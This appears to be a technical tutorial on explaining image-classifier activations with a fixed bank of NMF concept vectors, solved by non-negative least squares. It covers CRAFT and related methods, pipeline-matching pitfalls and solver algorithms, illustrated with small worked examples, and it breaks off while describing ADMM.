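# Explaining new images with a fixed set of concept vectors by non-negative least squares

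## What a fixed concept bank is and how it explains a new image

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in the pixels of a picture and outputs a score for each possible class, such as "chain saw" or "beagle". The scores come from millions of multiplications and additions, which don't give a person a usable reason for the label. One common remedy is a heatmap, which colours the pixels that influenced the score most. A heatmap shows where the evidence lies, but the viewer still has to guess what mattered about that region. Concept-based explanation tries to fill this gap by describing the network's internal state for a picture as a mixture of recognisable ingredients, such as fur or a saw blade, and reporting the amount of each.

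In the version described here, the set of concept vectors is computed once from many images and then stays fixed. For each later image, solving a small optimisation problem called non-negative least squares (NNLS) gives the amount of each vector.

### Activations, concept vectors and coefficients

The method splits the network at one of its layers. The layers up to the split form the encoder, g, and the rest form the head, h, so the prediction for an image x is h(g(x)). The encoder's output, g(x), is a vector called the activation, a. It has p entries; just before the final layer of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, p is 2,048. The head receives only the activation, so two images with the same activation must get the same prediction. This is why the method explains the activation rather than the pixels. An activation can belong to a whole image, a crop, or one location in an image,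 because convolutional networks keep a grid of such vectors until an averaging step called pooling merges them.

Single entries of the activation vector a often match nothing a person could name, so concept methods work with directions in the p-dimensional space of activations, each combining many entries. A concept vector w_j is a direction that people take to stand for one concept, such as wheels, stripes or glass (Hossain, Amirli and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Heatmaps*). The concept bank W is a p-by-r matrix whose columns are r concept vectors.

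The concept coefficients u are r numbers, one for each column, that say how much of each concept vector goes into the mixture:

Wu = u₁w₁ + u₂w₂ + … + u_r w_r

The mixture Wu is the reconstruction of a. The difference a − Wu is the residual, the part of the activation that the bank leaves unexplained. Doubling the length of w_j and halving u_j gives the same mixture, so a coefficient of 4 on one concept and 2 on another does not by itself mean that the first is twice as strong.

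### Learning the bank

The usual way to get W is non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which learns a bank and a set of coefficients together. Take n image crops, compute their activations, and stack these as the rows of an n-by-p matrix A. NMF then looks for an n-by-r matrix U and a p-by-r matrix W, neither with any negative entry, that

minimise ½‖A − UWᵀ‖²_F over U ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0.

The subscript F marks the Frobenius norm, which here means squaring every entry of the difference and adding up the squares. Row i of U holds the coefficients of crop i. The user chooses the number of concepts, r, beforehand, and r is far smaller than n or p.

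In practice, nonnegative matrix factorization tends to produce components that a person would recognise, though no theorem guarantees this for the activations of a neural network. *The Why and How of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Gillis, 2014) gives the intuition with 2,429 small grey-level photographs of faces, which the factorization must rebuild from only 49 basis images. Each basis image therefore has to be useful for many faces. A whole face makes a poor basis image because the method can only add images together, so it can't remove a nose that doesn't match. The method instead finds eyes, noses, moustaches and lips. When the data are word counts instead of pixels, the same procedure finds topics.

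Solving the NMF problem exactly is NP-hard, so nobody expects a method that solves every case quickly. The problem is also non-convex, as an example with a single number shows. If the activation is 1 and the bank has one concept, the task is to minimise ½(1 − uw)² over u and w. The pairs u = 2, w = ½ and u = ½, w = 2 both fit perfectly, but their midpoint, u = w = 1.25, has a product of about 1.56 and does not fit. A convex function cannot rise between two of its minima, so this one isn't convex. With w fixed at ½, the error is a parabola in u with a single lowest point.

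The same holds for full-sized matrices. When either factor is fixed, the problem in the other is convex, so any solution that no small change can improve is the best possible. Gillis explains that almost all standard NMF algorithms use this fact. They fix W and improve U, then fix U and improve W, and repeat until the error stops falling. In general, this is guaranteed at most to reach a stationary point, where the error has no downward slope to follow, and a different starting point may lead to a different bank.

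### The problem for one new image

Once the bank exists, the hard half of the work is over. For a new image, compute a = g(x) and

minimise ½‖a − Wu‖² over u ≥ 0.

This is the NNLS problem. It is one half of the alternating scheme above, applied to a single row with W permanently fixed. The ½ simplifies the derivative and doesn't change the answer. Fixing W has practical benefits as well as making the problem convex. An image's coefficients don't depend on the other images in the batch, and the third coefficient always refers to the same vector w₃. Rerunning NMF on each new set of images would lose both of these benefits.

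A bank small enough to check by hand will serve as the running example. Activations have three entries and the bank has two concept vectors:

w₁ = (1, 1, 0), w₂ = (1, 2, 0), and the new activation is a = (2, 1, 1).

The solution is u = (1.5, 0), which gives the reconstruction (1.5, 1.5, 0) and the residual (0.5, −0.5, 1). If w₁ stood for "saw blade" and w₂ for "tree trunk", the explanation would be 1.5 units of saw blade and no tree trunk. The active set is the list of concepts with coefficients above zero, and here it contains only the first concept.

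Allowing negative amounts would give a closer mixture. Taking u = (3, −1) gives 3w₁ − w₂ = (2, 1, 0), which matches the first two entries of a exactly and reduces the squared distance from 1.5 to 1. But this mixture uses three units of saw blade, then subtracts one unit of tree trunk to correct the overshoot. Neither coefficient describes the image any more, because each is large or small mainly to offset the other. Non-negative coefficients prevent this, since concepts can only add up and never cancel one another. Gillis gives a physical example from remote sensing. The light from one pixel of an aerial image may be 30% grass and 70% road surface, but it can't include a negative amount of grass.

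The non-negativity constraint also suits the data. Many image networks pass their activations through ReLU, a function that replaces every negative number with zero, so a has no negative entries. The concept vectors from NMF also have no negative entries.

A concept with a non-negative coefficient can still count against a class, because the coefficient measures how much of the concept is in the activation, not how the head uses it. In *Contrastive Concept Importance*, Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026) learned a bank from images of beagles and asked which of its concepts make a network prefer "beagle" to "English foxhound". One of the beagle concepts pushed the decision towards the foxhound.

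### The concept cone

Geometrically, the activations that some non-negative mixture of the concept vectors can match exactly form the concept cone. The cone starts at the origin, and scaling any point in it by a positive factor gives another point in it. *Fast Conical Hull Algorithms for Near-separable Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (Kumar, Sindhwani and Kambadur, 2012) defines the cone this way and uses it to describe both exact NMF and NNLS. Exact NMF finds r vectors whose cone contains all the training data. NNLS projects a point onto a fixed cone, so the reconstruction Wu is the point of the cone nearest to a, and the residual is the vector from Wu to a.

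In the running example, both concept vectors have a zero in the third entry, so the cone is a flat wedge in the plane of the first two axes. One edge runs along w₁, at 45 degrees to the first axis, and the other along w₂, at about 63 degrees. The activation is one unit above this plane, directly over the point (2, 1, 0). That point lies at about 27 degrees, outside the wedge on the w₁ side. The nearest point of the wedge to the activation is therefore on the w₁ edge, and w₂ gets a coefficient of zero.

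The bank can't reproduce this activation exactly, for two reasons. All its vectors have a third coordinate of zero, which accounts for 1 of the 1.5 units of squared error. The other 0.5 is the squared distance from (2, 1, 0) to the nearest point the bank can reach with nonnegative coefficients, and closing that gap would take a negative coefficient.

### CRAFT

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022; published at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2023) set out this reuse of a bank as a general method for image classifiers. It builds a separate bank for each class it explains.

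The first step is to collect the images that the network predicts as that class, whatever their human label. An image that the network mistakes for a shovel therefore goes into the shovel set. The aim is to learn what the network treats as a shovel, and a set of only correct predictions would hide the biases and failures that an explanation should reveal.

Next, Fel and colleagues cut crops from these images and resize each to the network's normal input size. An earlier method, ACE, cut out irregular segments and filled the space around them with a constant value, which can introduce artefacts. Modern networks are often trained on crops, so plain rectangular crops are closer to their training inputs. The encoder processes the crops, pooling reduces each crop's output to one vector, and NMF factorizes the matrix of these vectors. They used r = 25 in all their experiments.

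The concept vectors don't come with names, so a person works out what each one stands for by looking at the crops with the largest coefficients on it. For "chain saw", the concepts appeared to be the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. Only the first two are parts of a chain saw, which is useful to know about the classifier.

For any new input, including a full image, Fel and colleagues then keep W fixed and solve the NNLS problem. They write u as a row and the reconstruction as uWᵀ, which is the transpose of the column form. They also make a heatmap for each concept and test the explanations on people.

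Their opening example is a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a ResNet-50 classified as "shovel". The two most influential concepts were one that looked like dirt and one that looked like the ski pants people wear to clear snow from a driveway. This is a plausible diagnosis of the mistake, but it also shows a limit of any fixed bank. NNLS always returns the nearest mixture of the bank's concepts, even when that mixture is a poor match. Here the concepts came from images the network had classified as shovels, so the astronaut's trousers had to be described with those concepts, and ski pants were presumably the closest.

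Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) used a fixed bank of learned concepts before CRAFT did. In *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, they learned concept vectors by NMF, then kept them fixed and used them to score the activations of new images. They worked with the vector at each image location, whereas CRAFT pools over a crop, and they tried banks of 5 to 50 concepts for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

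Visser and colleagues (2026) still use this step, with 10 concepts per class, and Hossain and colleagues (2026) use it to turn the patches of an image into concept scores, on which they train a new classifier. In *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) instead build the bank from named concepts. A language model proposes concepts for a class, such as "pointy ears" for a cat. CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture and a phrase match, then scores how well each location in the training images matches each concept. They fix those scores as the coefficients and learn only W, so each column has a name from the start. For a new image, they hold W fixed and solve for the coefficients by NNLS, as the other methods do.

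A fixed bank can also come from outside the network. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) uses a ready-made dictionary whose elements are in the input space. The method rebuilds the input from a few of these elements, feeds the rebuilt input to the model, and divides the prediction among the elements. The dictionary can be reused with other models that take the same kind of input, whereas a bank of activation vectors is meaningful only at the network layer it came from.

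## Preparing the bank and the new activation so that they match

NNLS produces coefficients for any vector with p entries, including an activation from the wrong layer or from an image with its colour channels swapped. These coefficients look as plausible as correct ones. The new activation therefore has to go through the same steps as the activations that produced the bank.

### The matching rules

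The bank and the new activation must be computed with the same network weights, layer, image preprocessing, pooling and any shift or centring. If a step uses a number computed from the training data, such as the mean activation, that number should be stored with W and reused, because recomputing it for each new batch would make an image's coefficients depend on the other images in the batch.

In the running example, the activation (2, 1, 1) has a squared length of 6, and the bank leaves 1.5 of that, or 25%, unexplained.

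| Treatment of the new activation | Activation | Coefficients | Unexplained share of squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | (2, 1, 1) | (1.5, 0) | 25% |
| Wrong layer, imitated by swapping the first two entries | (1, 2, 1) | (0, 1) | 17% |
| Stray constant of 1 in every entry | (3, 2, 2) | (2.5, 0) | 26% |
| Sum over 49 locations instead of their mean | (98, 49, 49) | (73.5, 0) | 25% |

The residual is a poor way to detect these mismatches. Using the wrong layer changes the explanation from saw blade to tree trunk, yet improves the fit. This mistake is easy to make in ResNet-50, where all three blocks of the last stage output 2,048 numbers per location, so a bank from one block has the right shape for the others. The stray constant raises the saw blade coefficient by a whole unit, because w₁ happens to resemble a constant vector, but barely changes the unexplained share.

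Summing instead of averaging multiplies the activation by a positive number, which multiplies its coefficients and residual by the same number. The share and the ranking of concepts within the image don't change, but fixed thresholds stop working. For example, *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* (Mutahar and Miller, 2022) trained a decision tree on concept scores. If the tree had learned its thresholds from averages, giving it sums could send images down the wrong branches.

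Other pooling mistakes change the direction of the activation as well as its length. Suppose an image has two patches with activations (2, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0). Their mean is (1.5, 2, 0), which the bank fits exactly with u = (1, 0.5). Taking the larger value of each entry gives (2, 3, 0), which the bank also fits exactly, with u = (1, 1). Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patch vectors, add a choice between averaging those vectors and reading an extra vector called the class token. Both results have the same number of entries, so mixing them up again causes no error.

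The effects of preprocessing errors are the hardest to predict because the encoder is nonlinear. A different resizing method may barely matter, while forgetting to normalise the colours can alter every entry of the activation.

A better test than the residual is to run a crop from the bank's training set through the new pipeline and compare the coefficients with the crop's stored row of U. When NMF has converged, each row of U solves the NNLS problem for its own crop, so the two should agree closely. If the bank allows several equally good solutions, the test should compare reconstructions instead.

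The method of computing coefficients must match too. *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (2024) scores new activations with the product Wᵀa instead of solving a least-squares problem. In the running example this gives (3, 4), so the tree trunk, which NNLS leaves out, gets the largest score. The product measures how well each vector aligns with the activation separately, so the same content raises the scores of all the concepts that overlap on it.

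### Activations with negative entries

NMF requires activations without negative entries, since the product of two non-negative matrices has none. NNLS constrains only u, so a and W may both contain negative entries. For the activation (2, 1, −1), the bank in the running example gives the same coefficients as for (2, 1, 1).

The restriction therefore matters when building the bank and is a problem for transformers. *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery* (2024) attributes their negative activations to the GELU function, which transformers use where many older image networks use ReLU. The manual for Xplique, a software library that includes CRAFT by Fel and colleagues, warns users to supply only positive activations.

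One way around this is to replace negative entries with zero before running NMF, as *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* does. But this makes (2, −3, 1) and (2, 0, 1) identical, although the head may produce very different outputs for them.

*SCoCCA* (2026) instead shifts the data for its NMF comparison by subtracting the lowest entry in the training matrix from every entry. This loses no information, but the bank has to reconstruct the constant this adds to every activation, so some concept vectors will partly represent the shift. A new image needs the same shift. Any of its entries that were below the training minimum will still be slightly negative, which does no harm in NNLS.

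The third option is to change the factorization. Semi-NMF keeps the coefficients non-negative but lets the concept vectors have either sign. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) uses it for models that handle both images and text, then codes new inputs by a non-negative fit with a penalty on large coefficients. *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery* uses Convex NMF, which accepts negative data by building one factor from weighted averages of the data. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) warns that preprocessing for classical NMF may distort the activation space and finds that most empirical work has turned to Semi-NMF. It reports results competitive with sparse autoencoders in small evaluations, but few systematic comparisons at scale.

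One attraction of non-negative coefficients is that concepts can only add up, but this holds fully only when the concept vectors are non-negative too. With signed vectors, entries can cancel even when no coefficient is negative. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1), each with a coefficient of 1, sum to (2, 0).

Principal component analysis (PCA), another way to find directions in data, first centres the activations by subtracting their mean, whereas NMF does not. After centring, an image with less grass than average lies in the opposite direction from the grass vector. A non-negative coefficient cannot express that, so the grass coefficient is typically zero, as it is for an image with an average amount of grass. A coefficient from centred data therefore measures an excess over the average, and it would be wrong to caption a zero coefficient "no grass".

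### Kinds of bank

Many kinds of bank fit the same equation. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, describe both supervised and unsupervised methods as ways of choosing a concept cone. In their account, one bank can recover another bank's concept exactly when that concept's vector lies in the first bank's cone. We can check this by solving NNLS with the concept vector in place of the activation. The bank in the running example can recover (2, 3, 0), which is w₁ + w₂, but not (1, 0, 0).

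CRAFT and ICE, the method of Zhang and colleagues, both build one bank per class. Each bank is small and its vectors suit its class, but the user has to choose a bank for each new image, normally the one for the predicted class. Concept numbers don't correspond across banks, so concept 3 in the beagle bank is unrelated to concept 3 in the shovel bank.

Placing the columns of several class banks side by side lets the solver use concepts from all of them to explain one image. The residual can't grow, because the solver can still set the added coefficients to zero. But the coefficients do change, so combining the solutions from the separate banks won't give the joint solution. For (1.5, 2, 0), a bank with only w₁ gives 1.75 and a bank with only w₂ gives 1.1, but the joint solution is (1, 0.5). The joined bank can also become very large. With 25 concepts for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes,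 it would have 25,000 vectors in 2,048 dimensions, and many dog classes would presumably contribute their own version of grass.

The decoder of a sparse autoencoder can serve as the bank W. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few of many directions. Its encoder computes non-negative coefficients in a single pass, and its decoder holds the directions. Many versions also add a fixed bias vector to the reconstruction, which must be subtracted from the activation before solving. NNLS finds the best non-negative coefficients, so it fits at least as closely as the autoencoder does with its own. But because the coefficients differ, labels that people gave to the directions by looking at the encoder's output may no longer apply. Rocchi and colleagues also warn that small changes in training or dictionary size can produce very different directions with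 a similar reconstruction error.

**Text embeddings.** CLIP places images and phrases in one shared space, so the vector for "coffee" can act as a concept vector without any training images. In *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) built a bank from 10,000 common words and 5,000 two-word phrases. They found that CLIP's image and text vectors occupy two separate cones, which prevents a non-negative mixture of words from matching an image. They therefore subtracted the average image vector from the image and the average vocabulary vector from the words, then rescaled all the vectors to length 1. Subtracting the same mean from both would leave the gap in place. Removing the alignment worsened the results on all three of their measures.

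Even with it, the reconstructions worked well for classifying images but were often no closer to the original vectors than reconstructions from random directions. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that CLIP also encodes non-semantic information, which words can't capture. That may be right, but the explanation still leaves out much of the activation.

**Atoms designed by hand.** The dictionaries in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (October 2026) describe the input itself, so the choice of layer doesn't matter, but the scaling of the input does. One dictionary for handwritten digits has 10,001 atoms. 10,000 of them are Gabor filters, which are small striped patterns, in every combination of 20 orientations, 20 sizes and 25 positions. The last is a constant atom that absorbs the image's mean brightness, which serves the same purpose as centring. Each Gabor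 atom has a known orientation, size and position, so nobody has to guess what it represents. But this dictionary fits the images less closely, with a mean squared error of 0.032, compared with 0.017 for a learned dictionary of only 800 atoms.

Another dictionary holds reference spectra of 23 microbial isolates, each measured 48 times. A contaminant missing from such a library can't appear in the explanation. The method keeps the residual as an extra atom, so the classifier still receives the exact original input.

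These dictionaries allow negative coefficients, which NNLS does not. A Gabor filter has light and dark stripes, and a negative coefficient swaps them. To use such atoms with NNLS, one would add the negative of each atom as a separate column. The microbial spectra wouldn't need this, since a sample can't contain a negative amount of a bacterium.

### Coefficients have no common scale

Doubling w_j halves u_j, so comparisons between concepts must account for the lengths of their vectors. The patch (2, 1, 0) gets 1.5 units of w₁ and the patch (1, 3, 0) gets 1.4 units of w₂. The first coefficient is larger, but w₁ has length √2 ≈ 1.41 and w₂ has length √5 ≈ 2.24. Multiplying each coefficient by the length of its vector gives contributions u_j‖w_j‖ of 2.12 and 3.13, which reverses their order.

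Rescaling every concept vector to length 1 before solving makes the coefficients equal to these contributions. Plain NNLS gives the same contributions with or without this rescaling. Rescaling does matter when there is a penalty on the size of the coefficients, because a long vector needs only a small coefficient and so is penalized less. The columns of banks from separate NMF runs should therefore be rescaled before the banks are joined and a penalty is added.

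Contributions are still not percentages of the activation, because they don't generally sum to the length of the reconstruction. For (1.5, 2, 0) they are 1.41 and 1.12, which sum to 2.53, while the reconstruction has length 2.5. The gap is small because w₁ and w₂ point in similar directions. Two vectors at right angles with contributions of 3 and 4, which sum to 7, would give a reconstruction of length 5. Length also depends mostly on the activation entries with large values, even if they don't affect the head's output, so a large contribution may have little effect on the prediction.

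A concept's coefficients can be compared across images without rescaling, as long as W and the pipeline stay fixed. A coefficient can also be judged against the same concept's coefficients on other crops. To split a concept into finer ones, Fel and colleagues select the crops whose coefficient exceeds the 90th percentile for that concept. Changing the length of w_j doesn't affect this selection, but it will include about a tenth of the crops even when the concept is in all of them or in hardly any.

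### One activation per image or one per location

A convolutional network produces a grid of activation vectors, and the bank can be applied to their average or to each one. *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (2018) worked per location, stacking the vectors from all locations of all images into one matrix and running NMF on it. The order of the rows doesn't affect the result, so the factorization uses no information about which vectors were neighbours. The images can also differ in size.

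ICE does the same for each class, usually with the last grid before pooling, so a new image gets a set of coefficients for every location. In many networks, only averaging and one linear layer follow this grid. In these networks, averaging the coefficients splits the class score exactly into a part for each concept, the constant of the linear layer, and a part for the average residual, which shows how much of the score the concepts miss.

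Zhang and colleagues also tested whether people could recognise the concepts. Each of the 157 participants saw an image with one concept highlighted and chose the matching concept from five candidates. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, people chose correctly 74.4% of the time with NMF concepts, 66.3% with clusters and 37.8% with PCA. NMF clearly beat PCA, but its lead over clustering was not statistically significant for this network. The test supports NMF as a source of recognisable vectors, but gives little evidence about whether an image's coefficients are right.

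Pooling before or after solving gives different answers, as the two patches show:

| Activation | Coefficients | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Patch (2, 1, 0) | (1.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| Patch (1, 3, 0) | (0, 1.4) | 0.2 |
| Mean of the patches, (1.5, 2, 0) | (1, 0.5) | 0 |

The mean of the two patches fits exactly even though neither patch does. One patch lies below the concept cone, at about 27 degrees, and the other above it, at about 72, but their mean is inside the cone, at 53 degrees. Pooling can therefore hide misfit at individual locations. If every location fits exactly, the mean does too, because an average of points in a cone stays in the cone. Averaging the two patches' coefficients gives (0.75, 0.7), which is not the solution for the mean.

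The difference also affects how the class score is divided among the concepts. Suppose the head uses only the second entry, so that the mean activation scores 2. If we solve after pooling, each concept contributes 1 and the residual contributes 0. If we solve at each location, w₁ contributes 0.75, w₂ contributes 1.4 and the average residual contributes −0.15. The contributions add up to 2 in both cases, but the tree trunk gets the larger share only when we solve at each location.

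Solving at each location takes more computation (49 small problems for a 7-by-7 grid), but it keeps the information needed to draw heatmaps. Akash and colleagues also solve at each location, then pool the reconstruction before passing it to the head. Fel and colleagues object that ICE finds localised concepts, so that grass at the bottom of an image counts as a different concept from grass at the top. This can happen if the activations differ between top and bottom, for instance because the grass has different surroundings. The factorization can't separate them by position alone, because its input doesn't include positions.

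Someone who wants a single set of coefficients for the image can still compute the residual at each location as a check. The Xplique manual strongly recommends splitting the network before global average pooling, which keeps the spatial grid needed for this check.

### From crops to full images

By design, CRAFT learns its bank from crops but applies it to full images, which breaks the matching rules. Crops are better for learning the bank because each is likely to contain only one or two concepts. Xplique uses 64-pixel crops by default. Enlarging one to a typical input size of 224 pixels magnifies it 3.5 times, so fur in the enlarged crop is much coarser than the same fur in the full image.

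In *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) justify using crops, as CRAFT does, on the grounds that the networks were trained on cropped images. This reasonably answers the worry that crops are unfamiliar inputs, though a 64-pixel crop covers only about 8% of a 224-pixel image, around the smallest area that the usual ImageNet training recipe samples. But applying the bank to a full image also assumes that the image's activation is a sum of the activations of its parts, and training on crops doesn't show that.

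Bhalla and colleagues tested something close to that assumption for CLIP. They placed two pictures in opposite corners of a blank image and looked for the mixture of the two separate vectors that best matched the vector of the combined image. With ImageNet pictures, the weights were nearly equal, averaging 0.48 and 0.45. The cosine similarity between the mixture and the real vector averaged 0.76, where 1 means the same direction, which leaves about 42% of the squared length unexplained. Any two CLIP image vectors already tend to point in similar directions, so 0.76 somewhat overstates the fit. A convolutional network with average pooling may behave more additively because its pooled activation is an average over locations, but each location also responds to surroundings that a crop would remove.

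One can measure the shift by comparing the unexplained share for full images of the class with the share for crops that NMF did not train on. A higher share for full images means that the bank misses something that crops don't contain, such as the overall layout of the scene. A similar share is weaker evidence that there is no shift, because averaging can hide differences. Cutting the new image into crops of the training size and solving for each one gives the closest match, but it requires running the encoder once per crop. Kondapaneni and colleagues do this when they compare two networks. They pool the crops from both networks' image sets, then use each network's own bank to recompute the coefficients of every crop by NNLS.

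## Computing the coefficients

Once the activation matches the bank, the remaining task is to find the u ≥ 0 that minimises ½‖a − Wu‖². Many algorithms can do this, and a line or two of code can check whether any algorithm's answer is correct using the same short set of conditions.

### The optimality conditions

Write e for the residual a − Wu. The inner product w_jᵀe, found by multiplying matching entries and adding up the results, shows how the error responds to concept j. Raising u_j by a small amount t changes ½‖e‖² by about −t·w_jᵀe. If the inner product is positive, using more of the concept reduces the error. If it is negative, using less would help, but that is possible only when u_j is above zero. At the solution neither change helps, so every concept satisfies

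u_j ≥ 0, w_jᵀe ≤ 0 and u_j · w_jᵀe = 0.

At a solution, every concept in the active set has a zero inner product with the residual, and every unused concept has an inner product of zero or less. These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for NNLS. Because NNLS is convex, any u that meets them is a solution.

The residual is perpendicular to each concept vector with a positive coefficient and at least 90 degrees from each of the others. In the running example, it is 90 degrees from w₁ and about 101 degrees from w₂.

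We can use the conditions to check any claimed solution quickly by computing Wᵀ(a − Wu) and looking at the signs of its entries. Here are four candidates for the running example.

| Coefficients | Squared error | w₁ᵀe | w₂ᵀe | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 0) | 1.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Passes |
| (0, 0.8) | 2.8 | 0.6 | 0 | Fails, because more saw blade would reduce the error |
| (3, 0) | 6 | −3 | −5 | Fails, because less saw blade would reduce the error |
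| (3, −1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | Fails, because one coefficient is negative |

On a computer the inner products of the active concepts are rarely exactly zero, so the test needs a tolerance. A fixed tolerance is a poor choice because the inner products grow with the lengths of a and w_j. Dividing each one by ‖a‖‖w_j‖ removes this dependence.

A concept can be present in the image even if its inner product with the residual is negative. The tree trunk has a larger inner product with the activation than the saw blade does, but once the saw blade is in the mixture, adding any amount of tree trunk makes the fit worse.

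Fel and colleagues write the same conditions with a dual variable, an extra number for each concept. For NNLS it equals −w_jᵀe, so the dual variables in the running example are 0 and 0.5. The 0.5 is the rate at which ½‖e‖² would start to rise if we increased the tree trunk coefficient from 0. They need the dual variables to differentiate the solution when they draw concept heatmaps.

### The Lawson–Hanson algorithm

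If the active set of concepts is known, ordinary least squares on those concepts gives their coefficients, and the other coefficients are zero. Finding the set is the hard part. A bank of 25 concepts has 2²⁵ possible sets, or about 34 million, so trying them all for every image is impractical.

Charles Lawson and Richard Hanson published a method in 1974 that searches through these sets efficiently. It starts with no concepts and repeats the following steps:

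1. Compute the inner product of every unused concept with the residual. If none is positive, stop.
2. Add the concept with the largest inner product to the active set.
3. Fit the concepts in the active set by ordinary least squares. If all the coefficients are positive, accept them and return to step 1.
4. Otherwise, move from the old coefficients towards the new ones until the first coefficient reaches zero. Remove that concept and return to step 3.

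(Optimisation textbooks often use "active set" for the opposite group, the coefficients held at zero, because those are the constraints in force.)

In the running example the residual starts as the whole activation, (2, 1, 1). Its inner products with w₁ and w₂ are 3 and 4, so w₂ enters first. The best coefficient for w₂ alone is its inner product divided by its squared length, 4/5 = 0.8. This reduces the squared error from 6 to 2.8 and leaves the residual (1.2, −0.6, 1).

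The inner product of w₁ with this residual is 0.6, so w₁ also enters the active set. Fitting both vectors by ordinary least squares gives (3, −1), which isn't allowed. The algorithm therefore moves along the straight line from (0, 0.8) towards (3, −1). Four ninths of the way along, at (1.33, 0), the second coefficient reaches zero and w₂ leaves the active set. Refitting w₁ alone gives 3/2 = 1.5. The inner product of w₂ with the new residual is −0.5, so the algorithm stops at (1.5, 0).

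The algorithm wrongly chose w₂ first, then corrected the choice. It chose w₂ partly because w₂ is longer than w₁, which inflates its inner product. With both vectors rescaled to length 1, the inner products would be 2.12 for w₁ and 1.79 for w₂, so w₁, the saw blade, would enter first and the algorithm would stop after one fit. Rescaling can therefore change the steps the algorithm takes, but the final reconstruction is the same.

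In exact arithmetic, the algorithm always finishes. Each time it returns to step 1, it has the best fit for its current active set, and that fit is better than all the earlier ones. It therefore can't repeat a set, and there are finitely many sets. In principle the number of steps could be huge, but in practice it is usually close to the number of concepts in the final explanation. The unused coefficients are exactly zero, so no threshold is needed to decide which concepts the explanation includes.

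### Clipping ordinary least squares

Solving ordinary least squares and then replacing the negative coefficients with zero can give a larger squared error than NNLS. In the running example, this turns (3, −1) into (3, 0), which has a squared error of 6, the same as an explanation with no concepts. The NNLS solution has a squared error of 1.5.

Clipping fails here because it removes the negative tree trunk coefficient without reducing the other coefficient, which is too large on its own. The problem gets worse as the concept vectors become more alike. If w₂ were (1, 1.5, 0), ordinary least squares would give (4, −2), and clipping this to (4, 0) would give a squared error of 14. The NNLS solution would still be (1.5, 0), with a squared error of 1.5.

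Refitting the concepts that survive clipping would fix both of these cases, but not all cases, because clipping can discard a concept that the NNLS solution uses. For example, if the bank contains the vectors (1, 1, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0), and the activation is (2, 5, 6), ordinary least squares gives the coefficients (6, −1, −4), so only the first concept survives. The NNLS solution is (4, 1, 0), which includes the second concept. Its coefficient was negative in the ordinary fit only because that fit also included the third concept.

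Clipping is harmless when the concept vectors are all at right angles to one another. The problem then splits into a separate parabola for each concept, and the solution is

u_j = max(0, w_jᵀa / ‖w_j‖²).

Non-negative vectors are orthogonal only if no two of them have a non-zero entry in the same position, so a bank of concept vectors from NMF will rarely be orthogonal. Clipping is also harmless when ordinary least squares gives no negative coefficients, as with the activation (1.5, 2, 0), because it then changes nothing.

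The pseudo-inverse, a standard way to solve least squares when the ordinary formula cannot be used, also ignores the non-negativity constraint. Fel and colleagues considered using it to compute how the coefficients change with the activation, but rejected it for this reason.

A clipped solution can still be a useful starting point. Akash and colleagues compute max(0, (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀa) for every location of a new image, then refine the result with projected gradient descent. They describe the refinement as optional, but it should be required for a bank with overlapping concepts, since without it the running example would keep its error of 6. The formula also works only if WᵀW is invertible, which it isn't when the bank is overcomplete or contains the same vector twice.

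### Projected gradient, coordinate descent and ADMM

Lawson–Hanson handles one activation at a time, and the sequence of active sets it tries depends on the activation. The alternatives repeat a simple update many times. The update has the same form for every activation, so they can process a large batch at once.

Projected gradient moves all the coefficients a short distance downhill and then sets any negative ones to zero:

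u ← max(0, u − η(WᵀWu − Wᵀa)).

The expression in brackets is −Wᵀe, the slope of the error, and η is the step size. If η is larger than 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of WᵀW, the coefficients can diverge. Akash and colleagues set η from the spectral norm of WᵀW, which equals that eigenvalue. In the running example the eigenvalue is about 6.85, so η = 1/6.85 ≈ 0.146 is a safe choice. This method also clips negative coefficients to zero, but the other coefficients can readjust after each clip.

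To bring both coefficients within 0.001 of (1.5, 0), the method takes 37 steps from zero and 22 from the clipped solution (3, 0), although both starting points have the same error. The clipped solution already has the right active set. From zero, the first step raises the tree trunk coefficient too high, and the method takes until step 23 to bring it back to zero.

Coordinate descent changes one coefficient at a time and moves it straight to its best value given the others:

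u_j ← max(0, u_j + w_jᵀe / ‖w_j‖²).

It then updates the residual and goes on to the next concept, with no step size to choose. Starting from zero, the running example takes one pass if w₁ comes first, because u₁ goes directly to 1.5 and u₂ stays at zero, but seven passes if w₂ comes first. Blondel and Dupre la Tour implement this update in *_cdnmf_fast.pyx* for scikit-learn, a machine-learning library for Python. The R package described in NNLM's *Fast And Versatile NMF* also solves its NNLS problems one coefficient at a time, and its developers say this is part of why it is fast. NMF researchers often call the method HALS, for hierarchical alternating least squares, when it updates one concept across all the activations before moving to the next.

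The third method, the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), keeps two copies of the coefficients. One copy, v, fits the activation and may go negative. The other, u, obeys the constraint. A third vector, d, records how far the two have disagreed and pulls them together. In its standard form, one round is

v ← (WᵀW + ρI)⁻¹(Wᵀa + ρ(u − d))

u ← max(0, v + d)

d ← d + v − u

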